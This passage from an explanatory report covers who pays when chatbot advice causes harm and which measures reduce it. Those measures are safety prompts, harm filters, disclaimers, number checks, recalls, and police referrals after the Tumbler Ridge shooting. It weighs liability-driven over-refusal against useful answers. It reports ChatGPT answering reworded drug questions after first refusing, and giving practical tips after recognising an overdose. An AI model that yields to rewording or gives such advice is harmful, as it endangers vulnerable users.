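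| The victim makes a bank transfer to a fraudster | The victim | The two banks, half each |
| The victim pays a fake shop by credit card and receives nothing | Not the victim, if they dispute the charge in time | Not the victim, if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000; otherwise it depends on the card network's rules |

American law limits a customer's liability for payments they never approved. For a stolen debit card, the limit is generally $50 if the customer reports the theft within two business days. These limits do not cover transfers the customer made. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Banks Say You Authorized It* that banks refuse claims because customers supplied account details or confirmation codes, or took part in the transaction.

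However, someone who gives their login details to a fraudster may still have a claim. In 2021 guidance, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that a transfer is unauthorised if a fraudster tricks someone into revealing their login and then makes the transfer. Two callers to the same fake helpline could therefore have different rights, depending on whether the caller or the fraudster made the transfer. Thoelcke adds that no rule yet settles who pays when an AI assistant with access to a bank account makes a mistake.

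Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms in Britain have had to refund most customers who are tricked into transferring money to a fraudster. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. The sending firm may deduct up to £100 from the refund. A firm can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring its specific warning about the payment, but not if the customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The scheme doesn't cover card payments or transfers abroad.

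British banks therefore have a financial reason to question suspicious transfers. Neither country's refund rules require the AI company that supplied the phone number to pay anything.

### Should the developer pay?

A developer can change millions of replies at once, whereas each victim can only be more careful. The developer also has the transcripts, while other people between the advice and the harm may not know that an AI was involved. If the developer pays nothing for injuries, patients, families, hospitals and banks bear the cost, and the developer has less reason to look for mistakes. Lawsuits can also reveal evidence that would otherwise stay private.

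The main objection is that liability can make answers too cautious. Suppose that an answer to a health question is worth an average of $1 to the user and earns the company 1 cent. It seriously injures one user in a million, at a cost of $500,000:

expected harm per answer = 0.000001 × $500,000 = $0.50

The answer benefits users overall, because $1 is more than $0.50. But a company that had to pay for every injury would lose 49 cents on each answer, so it would do better to refuse the question. More generally, full liability discourages a useful answer whenever:

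company's gain < expected harm < user's benefit

Removing all liability creates the opposite problem, because the company would earn its cent even if each answer did $2 of expected harm and only $1 of good.

Negligence law can reduce both problems, because it makes a company pay only for carelessness. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. Suppose that asking the user one more question costs 2 cents and halves the injuries, preventing 25 cents of expected harm. A careful company asks the question, and then doesn't owe compensation for the injuries that remain. But companies can't be sure how a jury will judge a reply after someone has died, so some will still refuse to answer more often than they should.

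People who are harmed by a refusal rarely sue. A patient who would have gone to hospital after a direct answer may never learn that a vague answer delayed their treatment. A refusal could also leave people who can't get a doctor's appointment with no advice. Fear of lawsuits may already shape answers, as Chen and colleagues suggested about the hospital chatbot in Sichuan.

Conway let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component because it had contributed technology to Character.AI. Goldman also objects that if every company that supplies a model can be liable for whatever others build with it, suppliers may stop letting others use their models, leaving the market to a few large firms. But if suppliers were never liable, a small firm could build a dangerous health chatbot on someone else's model and have no money to compensate the people it injures.

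The case for liability is stronger when the company's own system had signs of the danger and could easily have given a safer reply. Examples are the practical tips ChatGPT gave Nelson after it had recognised an overdose, and advice to fast given to someone who has already mentioned an ulcer. Liability is harder to justify when a developer's software copied one false phone number from a convincing page, especially if the developer removes the number as soon as someone reports it.

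## What reduces the harm, and at which step?

A company that has to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, but it still needs to know what works. Someone can intervene at every step of the pathway: the developer can change the answer, the user can check it before acting, a bank or doctor can ask a question, and the company can warn people afterwards. Most tests of these measures examine only what the chatbot writes. Few track what people did, and hardly any count injuries or losses.

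### Telling the model to be careful

The easiest measure is to improve the system prompt, the set of instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The British trial of personal advice compared two versions. The short one told the model that it was an expert and should keep the user safe. The long one contained more than a dozen rules, such as collecting relevant medical history, checking whether a suggestion could be dangerous for the user, and referring them to an expert when necessary.

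The long version did not measurably change how often the model generated potentially harmful advice. Luettgau and colleagues report an overall rate of 0.09% of messages. Without the filter that replaced those messages, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

This is limited evidence against safety prompts. The trial compared a long safety instruction with a short one and did not test a prompt without any. Harmful messages were also so rare that only about ten people in each half of the advice groups would have seen one. Even if the long prompt had prevented half of these messages, a trial of this size could easily have missed the effect.

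Refusing to answer is a stronger measure, but it works only if the AI keeps refusing. ChatGPT refused Sam Nelson's first question about drugs, then answered later ones after he reworded them. Refusal also has a drawback when the answer would have been useful. Caution may have drawbacks too, and could partly explain why treatment changed in the hospital trial by Chen and colleagues.

Asking the user a question may prevent more harm than refusing to answer. If ChatGPT had asked the bromide patient why he wanted to replace chloride, his answer would have revealed the danger. The chatbots in the Oxford trial often lacked information about important symptoms and did not reliably ask for it. But the trial did not test a chatbot that always asked, so it can't show how many more users would have reached the right decision with one.

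The obvious remedy for false reassurance is to direct people to urgent care, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that this referral was often missing from the high-risk conversations they read. Including it doesn't guarantee that the person will go. Nelson, for example, kept chatting after ChatGPT told him to get emergency help.

### What a filter with 96% accuracy misses

A filter is a second program that checks each reply before the user sees it. Luettgau and colleagues built one from about 6,700 invented requests for advice and replies to them. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors rated the replies from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). The researchers then trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the ratings. During the trial, the chatbot wrote a new reply whenever the filter flagged one.

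The trained filter separated safe replies from harmful ones with 96% accuracy. The same model scored 77% without the training, and GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 93%.

However, the researchers left out the hardest cases by removing every reply with a middle rating of 2 and those on which the experts strongly disagreed. When the filter chose among all five ratings, it was right only 70% of the time. The experts themselves often disagreed, especially about mental health. The 96% therefore measures how well the filter recognises clear cases, but users may most need help with borderline advice.

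The 0.09% also depends on the filter, because the researchers reviewed only the messages it flagged. Any harmful message the filter missed reached the participant and was not counted.

High accuracy can also produce many false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, and that the filter is right about 96% of both the harmful and the safe ones:

- It catches 960 harmful messages and misses 40.
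- It also flags 39,960 of the 999,000 safe messages.

Nearly 98% of its flags would then be false alarms. The real filter flagged few messages in the trial, so it probably raised fewer false alarms in ordinary conversations. A false alarm did little harm in the trial because the chatbot just wrote another reply, but the same error rate would be intolerable if every flag led to a call to the police.

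Even a filter that interpreted every sentence perfectly would miss some dangerous advice if it checked only the text. It needs a list of official numbers to catch a fraudster's phone number, and a count across all users to catch a share tip given to thousands of people. It may also need the user's earlier conversations to catch advice that tells someone with an ulcer to fast, though using them reduces privacy somewhat.

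### Disclaimers have almost disappeared

Chatbots add disclaimers to medical answers less often than they used to. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, with each question asked three times. Explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

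The decline in disclaimers is real, but the starting point was not very good. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines. The researchers also did not count advice to consult a doctor, so the decline doesn't mean that chatbots stopped referring people to doctors. This may be why disclaimers nearly vanished even though, according to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI still told models in its published guidelines to direct users to licensed professionals.

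The same study reports that the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But one of its only four models from 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash, added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.05% figure.

The researchers want disclaimers to be compulsory in medical answers, but they did not test whether disclaimers change what people do. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small exploratory study, comes a little closer to testing this. In it, 52 people rated short paragraphs of advice with no disclaimer, a plain or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said the advice had influenced them.

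The question about the disclaimer's influence may not have worked, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.26 from people who saw the banner. One participant said a disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI by making it seem aware of its limits. The study did not require anyone to act on the advice.

There is no good evidence that standard disclaimers prevent harm. The British trial gave every group a warning, so it can't show whether the warning stopped anyone. A disclaimer also has to be visible when it matters, unlike the notice that scrolled off Thongbue Wongbandue's screen.

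### When is it worth checking first?

*Ask ChatGPT* sensibly recommends that users verify medical, legal and other high-stakes answers elsewhere, but the review offers no evidence that people do so when told to. Luettgau and colleagues conclude from their results that developers should build in strong safeguards rather than rely on users' discretion.

Nobody can check everything, so the effort should depend on how serious the act is and how easily the user could reverse it. A simple rule takes both into account:

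check first if: chance of error × loss > cost of delay

Loss here means what the user could not get back. Suppose an AI search tool gives an American woman a phone number for an airline, and the person who answers asks her to pay for a new ticket. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the number belongs to a fraudster. Finding the number in the airline's app would take five minutes, which she values at $2.

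| Payment | Average loss if the number is false | Chance of error × loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 by bank transfer, with no refund | $600 | $6.00 | Check first |
| $600 by credit card, with a 90% chance of a refund | $60 | $0.60 | Go ahead |
| $40 by bank transfer, with no refund | $40 | $0.40 | Go ahead |

At a 1% chance of error, she should check whenever she could lose more than $200. The figures are invented, and in practice the chance of error is the hardest of them to estimate. The table also omits anything else a caller might give away, such as card details that a fraudster could reuse.

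For health advice, the result of applying the rule depends on what the chatbot recommends. If it tells someone with chest pain to go to hospital, they should go at once, because a mistake would mean a wasted trip, while stopping to check could be fatal. If it says the pain is a strained muscle, they should call a nurse first, because the call takes minutes and a mistake could be fatal. Users should therefore accept advice to get urgent help more readily than advice to stay at home.

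An assistant that takes actions can apply such a rule itself by holding large or irreversible ones until the user approves them. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on assistants that go through a separate check before they act. The check's value depends on how many harmful actions it stops and how many harmless ones it also stops.

### Confirming the number, and asking again later

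A more specific check is to compare every phone number and web address with an official source, such as a bank card or the company's app. In Britain, dialling 159 connects callers to most of the large banks, so they don't need to search for a number.

An AI search tool could make the same comparison before it answers. It would probably avoid many mistakes if it gave only phone numbers from the company's own website. If it found no number there, it could say that the company may not have a helpline, which was the correct answer for Swiggy.

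The method fails when there is no official source, as with Russell & Bromley, or when the tool mistakes a copy for the original. A strict rule would also hide the genuine phone numbers of small businesses that have no website. The tests of AI answers counted false contacts, not victims, so they can't show how much money the method would save.

An assistant could also follow up. The morning after a conversation about dizziness, it could ask whether the dizziness had gone and whether the user had any new symptoms. If it had asked the bromide patient a month later what he was using in place of salt, he might have stopped taking bromide two months sooner. The company would also learn from the replies what happened after the conversation, which transcripts usually omit.

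People can be willing to answer follow-up messages. About 95% of participants in the British trial came back after two to three weeks, though the researchers paid them at least £18 an hour to do so. Ordinary users might ignore the message or find it intrusive, especially if someone else can see their phone. The British follow-up was meant to measure what people had done, not to prevent harm, so it is not evidence that such messages prevent harm.

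### Banks, shops and clinics

A bank can warn a customer, check that the name on the receiving account matches, or hold the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious transfer for up to 72 hours longer than before. A delay may work where a warning fails, because a fraudster who is still on the phone can explain a warning away but will find it hard to keep the customer on the phone for three days.

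British fraud figures don't yet show whether delays work. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted about 20% fewer cases of authorised-payment fraud in 2024 than in 2023, but losses fell only about 2%, to £451 million. Most of 2024 had passed before the new power and the compulsory refund scheme began, so neither can explain much of the change. A bank could measure the effect by delaying a random half of its borderline payments and comparing how many customers in each half lost money.

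Delays also affect honest payments, and a customer whose deposit arrives three days late could lose a flat. Banks could limit this by asking a question before delaying a payment, such as where the customer found the phone number or the shop. If the customer names a chatbot, staff can look up the company's real contact details before they release the money. Banks and police now seldom have a record connecting a fraud to an AI system, and the customer's answer would also provide one.

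The best evidence on what sellers can do comes from medicines. In 1998 Britain limited how many paracetamol tablets a shop could sell in one pack. Keith Hawton's group at Oxford University later estimated that there were 43% fewer suicides by paracetamol poisoning over the following 11 years than expected from the earlier trend. Other changes may have contributed, and people who overdose differ from people who follow bad dietary advice. Still, the estimate suggests that a small obstacle in a shop can save lives even when the seller knows nothing about the buyer.

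A firm that sells sodium bromide could ask buyers how they plan to use it. The bromide patient might well have answered truthfully, because he believed he was improving his diet, though someone determined to misuse a chemical would lie.

Doctors and poison centres can ask whether a patient has started, stopped or changed anything because of an AI's answer. When blood results are less distinctive than the bromide patient's, asking could save days in reaching a diagnosis. It could also reveal that a patient with epilepsy has stopped taking their tablets.

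Asking patients whether they have used a chatbot takes little time, and in the Sichuan trial most of the chatbot users who answered a survey said they had told their doctor about using it. None of the case reports or record searches compared patients whose doctors asked with patients whose doctors didn't, so any benefit to patients is still a guess. Doctors would also have to avoid blaming the chatbot too soon and missing another cause.

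### Recalling bad advice

Once a company learns of a dangerous answer, it can block the web page the answer came from, add an instruction for the model, or retrain it. These fixes protect people who ask later, but not those who already have the answer and may still be acting on it.

When advice turns out to be harmful, an AI company could do something like a product recall by searching its transcripts for that advice and writing to everyone who received it. An exact phone number is easy to find, but a suggestion to replace salt with bromide is harder because it can be worded in many ways, and the same sentence may be harmless in a conversation about cleaning. Anthropic's search for security incidents suggests that searching at this scale is manageable, at least when a company knows what it is looking for.

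Recalls would work best for harms that develop slowly. The bromide patient ate the chemical for three months, and someone given the wrong deadline for filing a lawsuit may have weeks to correct the mistake. But a traveller may call a false helpline within a minute of getting the number, long before the company knows it is false.

Owners returned or repaired only about 6% of the recalled consumer products already in their hands, according to figures the US Consumer Product Safety Commission presented in 2017. Manufacturers often don't know who bought their products, but an AI company has an email address for anyone who signed in. It can't reach people who used the service without an account, and it can't tell which users to contact once it has erased their conversations.

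A recall has drawbacks. The company has to search private conversations, and a notice about a sexually transmitted infection or a debt could appear on a shared screen. The company could reduce that second risk by withholding details until the user signs in. People would also learn to ignore notices if they received too many about minor errors. And because each notice is an admission that a claimant could use in court, a company may prefer to correct the model quietly. There seems to be no public example of an AI company recalling advice like this, so nobody knows how many recipients would change what they do.

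### The account that OpenAI did not report

A recall notice goes to the user, but in the most serious cases a company may have to decide whether to alert someone else, apart from any legal duty to report incidents. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025, when its systems flagged a ChatGPT account over chats describing gun violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the police.

About eight months later, in February 2026, the 18-year-old who had used the account carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to Canadian police, the shooter killed eight people and injured about 25 before dying by suicide.

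OpenAI staff had disagreed about what to do, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, a critic of OpenAI, states that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, some wanted to contact the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. British Columbia makes a similar allegation in a lawsuit it filed in California in September 2026 (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

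OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold. In a 26 February letter to Canada's AI minister, the company's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what they could see at the time.

To assess that judgement fairly, without hindsight, one would need to know how many accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. One would also need to see the chats. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the province's attorney general had asked for them without success. In October, OpenAI went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner for related documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

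It is unclear whether a police visit in the summer of 2025 would have prevented the shooting, or whether anything ChatGPT wrote contributed to the attack. The company did see a warning sign, but that does not show that ChatGPT gave harmful advice.

### What OpenAI changed

In the letter, O'Leary described a looser test for contacting the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to treat the risk as imminent. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to improve its detection of banned users who return. The shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

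O'Leary added that work on the criteria had started several months before the letter, so some of it probably came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, and might have found this one in time. A company that changes its criteria for what is dangerous should review its old decisions, for the same reason it should recall old advice.

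OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives a fuller account of the process. Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and a small number go on to a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI also announced tighter limits on practical information about weapons, particularly for teenagers.

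OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. The number also doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous, or whether the police stopped anyone. OpenAI plans to start publishing regular safety reports in early 2027. These would be much more useful if they included what the police found as well as how many people the company reported.

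### False alarms at a scale of 900 million users

In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Suppose that 90 of them were planning an attack, and that the company's checks found 80 of them but also wrongly reported one in 100,000 of the other users. The police would receive 80 real warnings and about 9,000 false ones.

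OpenAI's actual total is far lower, at roughly one referral for every 4.5 million weekly users. OpenAI keeps it low by setting a high threshold, which misses more of the people who are dangerous, but no threshold can avoid both missing dangerous people and referring harmless ones.

A false report can do serious harm. Edelson notes that OpenAI has warned that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person. Futurism raised the danger of "swatting", in which someone impersonates another person and makes threats so that armed police raid the victim's home. It also asked how OpenAI would locate users. If people expect their chatbot to report them, some who have violent or suicidal thoughts may stop mentioning those thoughts, and then nobody can direct them to help.

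The case for alerting the police is strongest when other people are in danger, the danger seems close, and the police could do something about it. It is much weaker when only the user is at risk. The company can then usually contact the user first, and someone the user trusts next, before it turns to the police. For example, if a user describes paying a fake helpline, telling them to call their bank is faster than reporting it to the authorities and reveals nothing to anyone else.

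OpenAI may notify a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager if it detects signs of acute distress, but it doesn't share the conversation. In February 2026 it announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact. Sam Nelson was 18 when he began asking about drugs, so a parent could have received a notice only if he had chosen that parent as his contact. A call to his mother might have brought help in the ten hours after ChatGPT detected an overdose, but someone who hides drug use from his family may not choose them as contacts.
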